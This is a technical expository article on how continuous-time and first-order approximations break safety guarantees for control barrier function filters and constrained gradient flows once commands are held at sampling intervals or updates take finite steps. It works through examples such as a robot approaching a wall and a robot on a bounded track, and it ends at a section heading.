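# How step-size and linearization assumptions undermine safety proofs for learning systems

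## Safety guarantees, finite steps and straight-line approximations

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system stays within stated limits whenever stated assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among its aims work toward guarantees that AI systems meet their specification, either by design or with a known probability. Many existing safety proofs for learning systems describe an idealized process in which time runs continuously, updates are infinitesimally small, or a straight line replaces a curved function. Actual programs take finite steps on curved functions, so a correct proof about the idealized process may not apply to them.

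Every guarantee consists of assumptions, a conclusion and a system to which they apply. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes AI safety guarantees in which a verifier establishes that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave. The guarantee therefore depends on the world model. If the model assumes that a controller reacts at every instant, but the real controller reacts twenty times a second, the proof does not cover the real controller.

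The same thing happens in ordinary software. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) explains that most proved properties have the form "assuming Y, X holds". The standard example is binary search, which finds an item correctly only if the list is in order. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more elaborate case. AI agents had written a file-compression program in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file of up to about a gigabyte returns the original. The blog's author then had another AI agent test the program on 105 million inputs. The proof was correct and the verified code had no memory errors, but the tests exposed a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct, and a crash in the part that reads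 archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem. In learning systems, the part that the proof doesn't cover is often the step size.

### Slopes, steps and policies

The derivative of a function is its slope at a point. For f(x) = x², the derivative is 2x, so at x = 1 the function rises at a rate of 2 units per unit of x. A function of several inputs has one slope for each input, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. The gradient of x² + 3y at x = 1 is (2, 3). Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, which is zero for a straight line and 2 everywhere for x².

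Gradient descent lowers a function by repeatedly moving its inputs against the gradient. In training, the function is the loss, which measures how badly a model does on its data, and the inputs are the model's parameters. One update replaces x with x − ηf′(x), where f′ is the derivative and η is the step size, often called the learning rate. For f(x) = x², starting from x = 1 with η = 0.1, the first update gives 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

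Gradient flow is the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as the step size goes to zero. On x², the flow from x = 1 follows the curve e^(−2t), reaching about 0.819 at t = 0.1. Gradient descent deviates slightly from this curve because it uses the gradient from the start of each step for the whole step. This is called Euler's method in numerical analysis, and Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, treat gradient descent as an approximate solution of the flow's equation. Replacing a continuous process with finite steps is called discretization.

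A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions or a language model chooses tokens, the word fragments it writes. Suppose a robot facing an obstacle brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, and an update changes both probabilities to 0.5. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event, which here is 0.4. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Averaging with the old policy's probabilities gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Reversing the comparison and averaging with the new policy's probabilities gives about 0.51, so the order matters. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than √(KL/2), which is about 0.43 in the first case. Total variation and KL divergence both measure a change in behavior, whereas step size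 measures a change in parameters, and a small change in one can accompany a large change in the other.

### A robot and a wall

Let x be the distance in meters between a robot and a wall, so that safety means keeping x at or above 0. Let the rule be that x may fall no faster than γx, for some constant γ. With γ = 10 per second, a robot 1 meter away may approach at up to 10 meters per second, and a robot 10 centimeters away at up to 1. (This is about the simplest example of a control barrier function, a function that is non-negative on the safe set and whose permitted rate of decrease keeps the system inside.)

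In continuous time the robot never crosses the wall. Write ẋ for the rate of change of x; the rule is then ẋ ≥ −γx. The quantity e^(γt)x(t) changes at the rate e^(γt)(ẋ + γx), which the rule keeps from being negative. So this quantity never falls below its starting value, and

x(t) ≥ x(0)e^(−γt).

The right-hand side keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. This property is called forward invariance. The argument is a special case of Grönwall's lemma, which *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) proves by the same multiplication.

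A computer controlling the robot measures x, commands the fastest approach that the rule permits, and holds that command for a sampling interval Δ. Within each interval, the robot no longer slows down as it nears the wall. It covers γxΔ meters before the next measurement, so x becomes x(1 − γΔ).

With γ = 10 and Δ = 0.05 seconds, each interval halves x, which is safe but slightly worse than the 0.61x that the continuous rule ensures. With Δ = 0.2 seconds, x becomes −x. A robot that starts 1 meter from the wall reaches it after 0.1 seconds and would be 1 meter beyond it at the next measurement. The command satisfied the rule when x was measured but violated it afterwards. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) makes the general point that a controller is not guaranteed to be safe if it meets the continuous-time condition only at the sampling instants.

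The computer-controlled robot also has a safety guarantee, but it requires an extra assumption. The discrete-time condition that Breeden and colleagues start from lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction of itself per step, and that fraction can't exceed 1. In the wall example the fraction is γΔ, so Δ must be at most 1/γ, or 0.1 seconds. The robot's speed is constant between measurements, so if it is safe at both ends of an interval, it is safe throughout. Systems with more complicated motion can be unsafe between samples even if they are safe at every sample.

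Gradient descent on f(x) = ½ax² follows the same arithmetic. The slope is ax, so each update takes x to x − ηax = x(1 − ηa), where the curvature a replaces γ and the step size η replaces Δ. In the table, x starts at 1 and γ or a is 10.

| Δ or η | Factor per step | x after one, two, three and four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 |
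| 0.20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, 5.0625 |

A negative value means a collision for the robot, so its step size is limited to 1/γ. In gradient descent, a negative value means only that the update overshot the minimum at 0, which happens whenever η exceeds 1/a. The process still converges as long as the overshoots shrink, but above 2/a they grow and it diverges.

With several parameters, the direction of largest curvature limits the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the limit, 2/a, is 0.1 in the steeper direction. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09. At 0.11, the steep coordinate oscillates with growing amplitude while the shallow one still approaches the minimum.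 When the function is a training loss, its largest curvature at the current parameters is called the sharpness.

### The error of a straight line

Behind all of this is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a function near a point by its tangent line:

f(x + s) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)s.

Linearization replaces a function with its tangent line at a point. If the curvature never exceeds L in absolute value, the error at distance s from that point is at most (L/2)s², because the slope changes by at most Lt over a distance t, and adding up these changes from 0 to s gives Ls²/2. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, gives the same proof for any number of inputs. Functions whose slope changes at a rate of at most L are called L-smooth, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces this condition as the one that makes the gradient reliable near the point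 where it is computed.

For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the slope is 2 and L is 2. With a step of 0.1, the tangent line gives 1.2 and the function gives 1.21, an error of 0.01. With a step of 1, the line gives 3 and the function gives 4, an error of 1. Making the step ten times as long therefore makes the error a hundred times as large. The bound is exact in both cases because the curvature of x² is constant. With a step of −1, the line gives −1, a value that x² never takes.

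In practice, we rarely know L, and a cautious guess makes the bound loose. Weissmann draws the bound for this same function with L = 10, which is valid because L need only be an upper limit on curvature. At a step of 1, the bound then allows an error of 5, so the value could lie anywhere from −2 to 8.

The error bound also explains the limits on the step size in gradient descent. Put s = −ηf′(x) into it, and the result is

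f(new x) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)f′(x)².

When η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive and the update lowers f. When η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least ½ and the update lowers f by at least (η/2)f′(x)². This second result is the descent lemma, which Chewi proves for functions of many inputs. Gradient flow needs no such condition because, as Chewi also shows, f falls along the flow at the rate f′(x)² whatever the curvature. The lack of a step-size condition explains much of the appeal of continuous-time proofs and much of the difficulty in transferring them to finite steps.

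### Three ways to lose a guarantee

A guarantee proved in continuous time can fail when a program runs in discrete steps. The original theorem contains no step size, so it can't be used to check whether a given step is small enough. A safety filter, for example, changes a proposed command as little as possible to meet a safety condition. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that the filter typically guarantees this condition only at the first instant of each time step. A similar gap arises in training, between gradient descent and its continuous-time version, gradient flow. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that if the loss curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, then for any chosen distance, some step size keeps the two within that distance however long training runs. For losses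 that curve downward in places, the step size that their worst-case bound permits shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Other guarantees cover finite steps, but only up to a certain size. The descent lemma, for example, stops applying when η > 1/L. Theorems about trust regions have similar limits. A trust region is a set of new policies close enough to the old one that estimates from the old policy's data are reliable. People exceed these limits when the permitted step would make training too slow, or when nobody knows the constant that sets it.

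A safety guarantee can also fail because it ignores curvature. Wang and Fazlyab (2025), in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP*, give the example of a point that must stay within a circle of radius 1, where x² + y² ≤ 1. Many algorithms check a linearized version of such a constraint. At (1, 0), which is on the circle, the linearized version rules out any outward movement but allows movement straight up, along the tangent. Moving up by t makes x² + y² equal to 1 + t², which is more than 1 for every positive t. A smaller step reduces the violation but doesn't remove it. Wang and Fazlyab's remedy starts by adding a term proportional to the square of the movement, which tilts the direction inward.

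The step-size and linearization assumptions overlap. Holding the robot's command for an interval Δ discretizes time, and it also linearizes by replacing e^(−γΔ) with its first-order Taylor approximation, 1 − γΔ. Distinguishing the assumptions is still useful because the fix could be a faster controller, a smaller update, or a correction for curvature, depending on which assumption fails.

### Void guarantees and observed failures

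A system can operate outside its guarantee without failing. If the sampling interval in the wall example is 0.15 seconds, the guarantee is void because the fastest permitted command takes x to −0.5x. But a robot that always approaches at half the permitted speed goes from x to 0.25x in each interval and never touches the wall. The same is true of software. According to Computer Things, programmers sometimes add an assumption only to make a proof easier, and the code can still be free of bugs when the assumption fails. Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks at step sizes where the sharpness rose to 2/η, the threshold beyond which training on a simple bowl-shaped loss would diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above that threshold, yet the loss kept falling over the long run.

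A program can also fail while its theorem remains true. The compression program crashed on a malformed archive, but its theorem about compression still held. So a crash does not refute a proof, and running for a long time without a crash does not restore a guarantee that no longer applies.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these two findings. A theorem covers every case within its assumptions, and a single counterexample, such as the circle, can disprove a general claim that a method is safe, but neither shows that a particular machine satisfies the assumptions. Experiments can show that a failure happened, at which settings and how often, but not that one will never happen. If the experimenter changed only the step size, the experiments can also show that the step size was responsible. A code audit can establish whether a program enforces the condition its theorem needs, even if the program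 has never failed. For example, anyone reading the compression program's source could have seen that no theorems covered its archive reader.

A paper's text is evidence of what its authors disclosed. Wang and Fazlyab, for example, point out that an earlier analysis of a constraint-respecting gradient flow does not address discretization, and that the property it proves may not hold once the flow is discretized. When a paper does not mention such a gap, its authors may have missed it, thought it too obvious to state, or closed it in the code without writing about it.

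## Theorems on barrier functions when commands are updated at intervals

The rule for the robot and the wall is a special case of a theorem that covers much more complicated systems. Let x now stand for the full state of a system, such as a robot's position and heading (or even a model's parameters during training). The state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command, f(x) is the motion that occurs without any command, and g(x) converts the command into motion. Let h be a function that is non-negative on the safe set and negative elsewhere. Its rate of change, ḣ, is the gradient of h multiplied by ẋ.

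In the form that Breeden and colleagues use, the barrier theorem has two hypotheses. First, the command at every safe state must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −γ(h(x)),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. In the wall example, γ(h) was 10h. Second, the command must be a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, which means that a small change in the state changes the command by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The safe set is then forward invariant, essentially because h is 0 at the edge of the set and the inequality doesn't let it fall any further.

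A held command violates the second hypothesis because the command depends on where the robot was at the last measurement rather than where it is now. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not cover any computer-controlled system, however short the sampling interval.

### Filtering a learned policy

Once a computer has measured x, the only unknown in the first inequality is u, which appears only to the first power. A safety filter can therefore find the nearest acceptable command by solving

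minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve it quickly. Its only input from the policy is the proposed command, so the policy can be a neural network trained without regard to safety. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) used a discrete-time program of this kind to correct a policy's unsafe commands while the policy was still learning by trial and error.

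The proof integrates the inequality over time, so the inequality must hold at every moment. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, note that the guarantee relies on computing and applying the command continuously.

Consider a robot on a track that must keep its position x between −1 and 1 meters. The command u is its velocity, which can't exceed 2 meters per second in either direction. Let h = 1 − x² and γ(h) = 2h. Then ḣ = −2xu, and the condition is

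−2xu ≥ −2(1 − x²).

At x = 0.5 this becomes u ≤ 1.5. If the policy outputs u = 2, the filter reduces the command to 1.5. If the computer then holds that command for Δ = 0.4 seconds, the robot travels 0.6 meters to x = 1.1, outside the safe set.

In this example, the plain filter keeps the robot on the track at shorter intervals, up to about 0.29 seconds, although this doesn't follow from the theorem. The robot reaches the edge soonest from x ≈ 0.41, the farthest position at which the filter still allows full speed, and that takes about 0.29 seconds.

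### A margin for the change between samples

The error at 0.4 seconds comes from curvature. While the computer holds u, the position after one interval is x + uΔ, so

h(x + uΔ) = h(x) − 2xuΔ − u²Δ².

The first two terms on the right are a straight-line prediction. For u = 1.5 they give 0.15, which is safe, but the neglected term u²Δ² is 0.36, so the true value is −0.21.

To correct for this, require h to keep at least the fraction 1 − 2Δ of its value over the interval. Substituting the expansion, canceling h(x) and dividing by Δ gives

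−2xu ≥ −2h(x) + u²Δ.

This is the original condition with an extra term. The term is awkward because it contains the square of the unknown command, but u² is at most 4, so it is enough to require

−2xu ≥ −2h(x) + 4Δ.

The margin is 4Δ, or 1.6. At x = 0.5 the condition becomes −u ≥ −1.5 + 1.6, so u must be −0.1 or lower, which means the robot has to back away from the edge.

The margin also protects the robot between measurements. At a time τ into the interval, h is at least (1 − 2τ)h(x) + 4τ(Δ − τ), and both terms are nonnegative when τ ≤ Δ ≤ 0.5. Breeden and colleagues prove this for the general case with a margin of ½Δη, where η bounds how strongly h can curve downward along any path the system could follow within one interval. In the example, the second derivative of h over time is −2u², which is never below −8, so η = 8 and the margin is again 4Δ. With this margin, the original safe set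 is forward invariant at all times, but computing η requires a model of the dynamics and the limits on the command.

The margin makes the filter more cautious. At x = 0.5, the inequality that still contains u²Δ would allow the robot to move outward at up to 1.05 meters per second, but the margin is calculated for a speed of 2, so the filter forbids any outward motion. Lowering the speed limit can let the robot move outward faster. With a limit of 1, the margin falls to 0.4, and the filter allows the full 1 meter per second, which takes the robot to 0.9.

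Older margins are much more cautious. They use Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast each term in the condition can change, and multiply these worst cases together. In the example, the formula that Breeden and colleagues start from gives a margin of about 15.8, and their first improvement gives 6.4. Even 6.4 would require a velocity of −4.9 at x = 0.5, which the robot can't reach. Breeden and colleagues also simulate a unicycle robot with ten updates a second, for which the oldest formula gives a margin of about 10⁵⁰ and the curvature bound gives 0.13.

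They also measure how much of the safe set each margin closes off. A shorter interval Δ allows a steeper γ, up to γ(h) = h/Δ. With that steepest γ, the filter in the example stops outward motion where h = 4Δ², which is 0.64 at 0.4 seconds but only 0.04 at 0.1 seconds. With the older margins, the closed-off band shrinks only in proportion to Δ.

A margin can also leave the filter with no solution. With γ(h) = 2h and an interval above 0.5 seconds, no command satisfies the condition at x = 0, the safest position on the track, because the left side is 0 for every command and the right side, −2 + 4Δ, is positive. Breeden and colleagues prove that a solution exists for short enough intervals if every safe state has a command that satisfies the continuous-time condition with a fixed amount to spare.

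Singletary and colleagues avoid a separate margin by checking the condition at every state the system could reach within one interval. From x = 0.5, the robot could reach any position between −0.3 and 1.3. Some of those positions are unsafe, so the check fails and a backup controller has to take over.

In many machines, the command sets acceleration rather than velocity, so it doesn't appear in ḣ and the basic filter can't restrict it. In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) build a new function from h and its derivatives in which the command appears, and add a curvature margin of the same ½Δ form. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the approach of bounding change within an interval to groups of cooperating agents.

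### Accepting a small overshoot

All these margins depend on constants that engineers may not know. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* that the constants are difficult to estimate and that cautious estimates force controllers to run at impractically high rates. They instead predict where a held command will take the system by the end of the interval, and apply the barrier condition to that prediction. Since exact predictions are rarely available, they approximate them with Runge–Kutta formulas, the simplest of which is Euler's method.

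The resulting guarantee is called practical safety. For any distance R > 0, however small, if the sampling interval is short enough, the state at the sampling instants stays inside a set that contains the safe set and extends at most R beyond it.

In the proof, the prediction error over one interval is at most Δρ(Δ), where ρ(Δ) shrinks to 0 along with Δ, so a single error can carry the state only slightly outside the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, and the barrier condition requires it to rise by an amount proportional to Δ. When Δ is small enough, this rise is larger than the error. But the theorem only establishes that a short enough interval exists. Finding its length in milliseconds requires bounds on ρ and several other quantities, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

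Taylor and colleagues also accept unsafe states between samples, which they say can be inconsequential or even undetectable at high sampling rates. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) disagree about what is acceptable, writing in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* that even a tiny violation could be catastrophic in some systems.

Their approach treats the held command as a disturbance. Suppose that the controller's output changes by at most K per unit of change in the state, that one unit of command changes ḣ by at most G, and that the state moves at a speed of at most B. After a time Δ, the state has moved by at most BΔ, so the held command differs from the one the controller would now choose by at most KBΔ. The barrier condition therefore weakens to

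ḣ ≥ −γ(h) − KGBΔ.

Bahati and colleagues use this to derive a version of practical safety that also holds between samples. The larger set where h ≥ −d is forward invariant if Δ is at most −γ(−d)/(KGB).

This bound can be very loose. Suppose the policy on the track always commands full speed to the right. Then K is about 6.8, G is about 2.1 and B is 2. To limit the overshoot to about 5 centimeters (d = 0.1), the bound requires an interval of 7 milliseconds or less, but the plain filter has no overshoot at intervals up to 290 milliseconds.

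To protect the original set, Bahati and colleagues add a push toward safety, which on the track is −2x/ε for some chosen constant ε. They prove that the original set is then forward invariant at all times, provided that the interval is short enough and that the command can influence h everywhere on the boundary. On the track, an interval of 0.4 seconds is too long when ε = 2.5, the value from their cruise-control simulation. At x = 0.5, the push lowers the command from 1.5 to 1.1, and after 0.4 seconds the robot is safely at 0.94. But at x = 0.4, it lowers the command only from 2 to 1.68, and the robot ends up outside the set, at 1.07.

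The authors acknowledge that the constants that determine a safe interval are hard to find in practice. As an alternative, they offer event-triggered control, in which the controller monitors the barrier condition and updates the command just before the condition fails, so no one has to calculate an interval in advance. However, the theorem assumes continuous monitoring, while a digital monitor also samples at intervals.

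### Conditions on the next state

The discrete-time condition from the wall example refers directly to the next sample. For any h, it is

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x_k), with λ between 0 and 1.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows without calculus that applying the inequality repeatedly gives h(x_k) ≥ (1 − λ)^k h(x_0), which is never negative. The filter needs an exact model of one interval, and with it the original set is safe at the sampling instants. On the track, the earlier choice of γ and Δ corresponds to λ = 0.8, and the condition allows velocities up to 1.05.

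Solving for u is difficult because standard solvers need the set of permitted commands to be convex, meaning that every average of two permitted commands is also permitted. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) notes that when the dynamics are linear, the constraint is convex if h is concave, meaning that its graph bends downward, as 1 − x² does. Obstacles usually make the set of permitted commands non-convex. For example, a robot facing a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right, but the average of the two commands would steer it into the pillar.

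The continuous-time filter doesn't have this problem because it linearizes h, which leaves a single half-space of permitted commands. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) shows that if we predict the next state with Euler's method and replace h with its tangent, the next-state condition becomes the continuous-time condition, with γ/Δ in place of γ. So the approximation that puts the robot outside the track also makes the filter easy to compute.

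Researchers have tried to keep the next-state condition while making it fast to compute. Cheng and colleagues allow only affine barriers, so the safe set has straight sides. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) describes the safe set through a matrix and obtains a convex program for some nonconvex sets. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) attributes the nonconvexity to safety conditions joined by "or". For example, the region outside a rectangular obstacle is a union of four half-planes, and a robot is safe if it is in any one of them. The paper's filter uses the current state to select which parts of the condition to enforce, which makes the constraint convex and less restrictive than the earlier matrix condition.

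None of this protects the system between samples. Tan and colleagues add a buffer for that purpose and call the result a zero-order control barrier function:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ h(x_k) − γ(h(x_k)) + δ.

Here γ(h) can't exceed h on the safe set, so the next value of h is at least δ. The buffer δ must be at least the product of the steepest slope of h, the system's top speed, and Δ. Within one interval, h can't differ from its final value by more than this product, so if it ends at δ or above, it was never negative. The original set is therefore safe at all times. The condition also works when commands set acceleration, as long as the prediction includes the command's effect on position. If the prediction has a known error bound, the engineer adds it to the buffer. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) develops a robust version for systems with uncertain dynamics.

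On the track, δ is 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. This equals the earlier margin, but it now applies to h itself. Because h never exceeds 1, no command satisfies the condition. With updates every 0.1 seconds, δ falls to 0.4, and the robot can use positions up to about 0.77.

In one simulation, Tan and colleagues used a smaller buffer δ than their formula requires. A cart started at speed 2 with an update interval of 0.1, and the slope of one of its barriers was 1, so δ should have been at least 0.2. They set it to 0.01. The cart stayed safe, but this doesn't follow from their theorem.

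The table compares the methods on the track at x = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4 seconds.

| Method | What the engineer must know | What stays safe | Highest velocity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continuous-time filter | Dynamics | Nothing guaranteed with held commands | 1.5 (unsafe) |
| Curvature margin (Breeden and colleagues) | Dynamics, command limits, curvature bound | Original set, at all times | −0.1 |
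| Approximate prediction (Taylor and colleagues) | Approximate model of one interval | Slightly larger set, at samples | 1.05 |
| Added push (Bahati and colleagues) | Several Lipschitz constants and bounds | Original set, at all times | No guarantee at this interval |
| Discrete-time barrier | Exact model of one interval | Original set, at samples | 1.05 |
| Zero-order barrier (Tan and colleagues) | Prediction, slope and speed bounds | Original set, at all times | None |

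Approximate prediction works well here partly because Euler's method is exact for a robot moving at constant velocity. As in the wall example, constant velocity also keeps the robot safe between samples.

### Learned dynamics and learned barriers

So far, f, g and h have been known formulas. When a program learns the dynamics from data, the filter must allow for model errors as well as the sampling interval. Cheng and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and subtract a multiple of that uncertainty from the predicted value of h. The safe set is then forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now a chosen probability of error. If the filter finds no acceptable command, it relaxes the condition, and the guarantee then applies to a larger set.

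*Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Niu, Zhang and Clark, 2021) guarantees safety at all times without a model, but it assumes that the engineer knows the Lipschitz constants of the unknown dynamics and bounds on the size of those dynamics. One term in the safety margin is proportional to the system's speed and doesn't shrink with the sampling interval, so faster sampling can't eliminate the margin. The filtering problem is nonconvex, and the paper splits it into two convex problems.

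A small training error in a learned barrier h is no evidence that the filter will work, because the filter uses the slope of h as well as its value. Suppose a neural network has learned 1 − x² + 0.01 sin(100x). Its value is always within 0.01 of the correct barrier, but its slope can be wrong by 1. At x = 0.5, the error almost cancels the true slope of −1. The plain filter would then allow the full 2 meters per second, and after 0.4 seconds the robot would be at 1.3. The sine term also raises the curvature margin from 1.6 to 81.6, which no command could satisfy.

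*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks that a trained network is negative at every unsafe state and that, wherever the network is non-negative, some available command satisfies the barrier condition. The method divides the state space into small regions and calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics over each one. If the bounds are too loose to show whether both properties hold in a region, the method divides it further. Testing sample points would not be enough, because a violation could lie between them. The linear bounds don't invalidate the proof, because they enclose the true functions instead of replacing them.

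The computation needed for such checks limits the size of the networks. Vertovec and colleagues report that their method handles larger networks than earlier verifiers could. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with piecewise linear networks. An earlier method for these networks had to go through the possible intersections of the linear pieces along the boundary of the safe set. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines verification with training. Its loss function covers whole sets of states, and a loss of 0 proves that the barrier is valid for the modeled system.

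A verified barrier can still fail when a computer holds each command constant until the next update. The barrier 1 − x² satisfies the continuous-time condition that Vertovec and colleagues verify, because standing still is an acceptable command at every position on the track. The robot nevertheless reached 1.1. To rule out such failures, the verifier would also have to bound the network's curvature and include the resulting margin. This is harder for piecewise-linear networks, because their slope jumps where two pieces meet, whereas Breeden and colleagues assume a slope that changes at a limited rate. The zero-order buffer suits these networks better because it depends on the steepness of h, not its curvature.

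*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) works in discrete time. Its network takes a state and a command and predicts whether the next state will be safe, so the filter needs no model while it runs. The network learns from recorded transitions, which already include the effect of holding a command for one interval. If it learns from a controller already known to be safe, and its error stays below a known bound, the paper proves that the system satisfies its constraints at the sampling instants, but not between them. The paper gives no formal guarantee for a network trained by reinforcement learning, because its error could be arbitrarily large.

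## Theorems on gradient flows that respect constraints

A barrier condition can also keep a model's parameters within a constraint during training. Suppose training minimizes a loss f(x), where x is the parameter vector, subject to g(x) ≤ 0. For a robot's policy, g might be the expected number of collisions minus the number its designers will tolerate. A point that satisfies the constraint is called feasible, and g is the negative of the barrier function h used so far.

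Ordinary gradient flow moves x with velocity −∇f(x) and ignores the constraint. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, treat that velocity as a proposed command and filter it. In their safe gradient flow, x moves with the velocity u that solves

minimize ½‖u + ∇f(x)‖² subject to ∇g(x)·u ≤ −αg(x),

where α is a positive constant. So x follows the negative gradient as closely as the linearized constraint allows. If there are several constraints, each contributes one inequality.

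Along the flow, g changes at the rate ∇g(x)·u, and the argument from the wall example gives g(x(t)) ≤ g(x(0))e^(−αt). A trajectory that starts feasible therefore stays feasible, and if it starts infeasible, its violation decays exponentially. The proof assumes that at every feasible point, some direction lowers every constraint that is at its limit. This ensures that u exists and varies smoothly enough with x. Allibhoy and Cortés also prove that f never increases along a feasible trajectory. Every equilibrium of the flow is a KKT point, where no permitted direction lowers f to first order.

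Optimization researchers call such a method "anytime", because stopping it early still yields a feasible answer. This matters if the policy controls a robot before training is finished.

### A tangent step on a disc

In Wang and Fazlyab's disc example, the constraint is g = x₁² + x₂² − 1 ≤ 0, and a step of size t along the tangent at (1, 0) violates it by t². The safe gradient flow can follow exactly that direction. If the objective is f = x₂, its negative gradient is (0, −1). This vector satisfies the linearized constraint at (1, 0), which is 2u₁ ≤ 0, so the flow's program returns it unchanged.

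The flow follows the circle to the minimum at (0, −1), but a finite step moves in a straight line and leaves the disc for every value of α. A program that shortened the step until the new point was feasible would therefore never terminate.

Repeated steps add up. While the constraint is binding, each step on the disc changes g to

(1 − αt)g + t²‖u‖².

Each step reduces the existing violation by the fraction αt, but the curvature adds a new violation. With α = 1 and t = 0.1, the total violation grows from 0.01 after the first step to about 0.048 after the tenth, then declines. With t = 0.01, it peaks at about 0.0045. This behavior resembles the practical safety that Taylor and colleagues prove for held commands.

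Allibhoy and Cortés discuss Euler steps only in a remark. In their preliminary experiments, the largest workable step size shrank to zero as α grew. They describe the result as "approximate safety" and leave the choice of step size to future work.

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) also linearizes the constraints at every step, and it has a related problem called the Maratos effect, familiar in optimization since Nicholas Maratos's 1978 thesis. Many versions of SQP shorten a step if it would raise a penalty function, which is the objective plus a multiple of the constraint violation. This test can force tiny steps even when a long step would make excellent progress toward the solution.

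A textbook example requires x to stay exactly on the same circle and minimizes 2(x₁² + x₂² − 1) − x₁, so the solution is (1, 0). From the point on the circle at an angle of 0.2 radians, the SQP step runs along the tangent and cuts the distance to the solution from 0.20 to 0.02. It also raises both the objective and the violation by about 0.04, so the test rejects it for any positive multiple of the violation. Curvature slows progress here, whereas in the safe gradient flow it leads to constraint violations. One classical remedy adds a second, smaller step back toward the constraint. Wang and Fazlyab point out that this makes SQP more robust but still doesn't keep every intermediate point feasible.

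### The quadratic correction

Wang and Fazlyab change the constraint in the program to

∇g(x)·u ≤ −αg(x) − w‖u‖²,

with w > 0. At the edge of the safe set, where g = 0, any nonzero velocity must now point inward, and a faster one must point inward more strongly.

At (1, 0) on the disc, the condition becomes 2u₁ + w(u₁² + u₂²) ≤ 0. With w = 1, the permitted velocities form a disc of radius 1 around (−1, 0), and the one nearest to (0, −1) is about (−0.29, −0.71). After a step of size t,

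g(x + tu) = t∇g(x)·u + t²‖u‖² = t(t − w)‖u‖²,

which is zero or negative as long as t ≤ w. A full step of 1 lands exactly on the circle, at about (0.71, −0.71).

The general proof uses the error bound for a straight line. If the slope of g changes at a rate of at most L, then

g(x + tu) ≤ g(x) + t∇g(x)·u + (L/2)t²‖u‖²
≤ (1 − αt)g(x) + t(Lt/2 − w)‖u‖².

For a feasible x, the first term can't be positive if αt ≤ 1, and the second can't be positive if Lt/2 ≤ w. If both conditions hold, the new point is feasible. On the disc, L = 2, so the second condition is again t ≤ w.

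The choice of w is a compromise. With w = 0.1, the direction at (1, 0) is almost tangent, and the largest safe step lowers x₂ by about 0.1. With w = 10, the velocity is small, and if α = 1 the largest step the theorem allows also lowers x₂ by about 0.1. With w = 1, the decrease is 0.71.

### Testing each step

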